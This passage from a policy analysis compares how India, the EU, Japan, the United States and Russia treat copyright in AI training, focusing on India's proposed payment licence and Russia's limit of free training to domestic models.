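Under the Indian committee's proposal, a developer would owe nothing until its system earned money, which protects start-ups and researchers. The Russian government could copy this rule when it writes its payment procedure. The committee also wanted developers to pay for commercial models they had already trained, an idea that Russia's Codification Council dropped.

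Nasscom, India's technology industry association, disagreed with the rest of the committee and asked for an exception like the EU's, which would allow free training unless rights holders opt out. The department published the committee's paper as a proposal for public comment, and parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act before anyone owed a payment.

### Free training for domestic models only

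None of these places limits free training to domestic models. The EU distinguishes scientific research from other mining, and Japan looks at the purpose of the copying. An American court would apply the same four fair use factors to a Chinese developer as to an American one. The Justice Department's argument is about American competitiveness, but if Stein accepts that training is fair use, foreign companies that train in the United States will benefit too. India's licence would also be open to foreign developers.

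Whether a company can rely on a country's exception usually depends on where it makes its copies. For example, a Russian company that trained a model in Tokyo could use the Japanese exception. Law 243-FZ, however, would not cover a Japanese company that trained a model in Moscow.

Limiting the exception to Russian models does little to hold back the strongest foreign competitors, because they train abroad under other countries' laws. The limit mainly affects developers in Russia that don't have a sovereign or national model.
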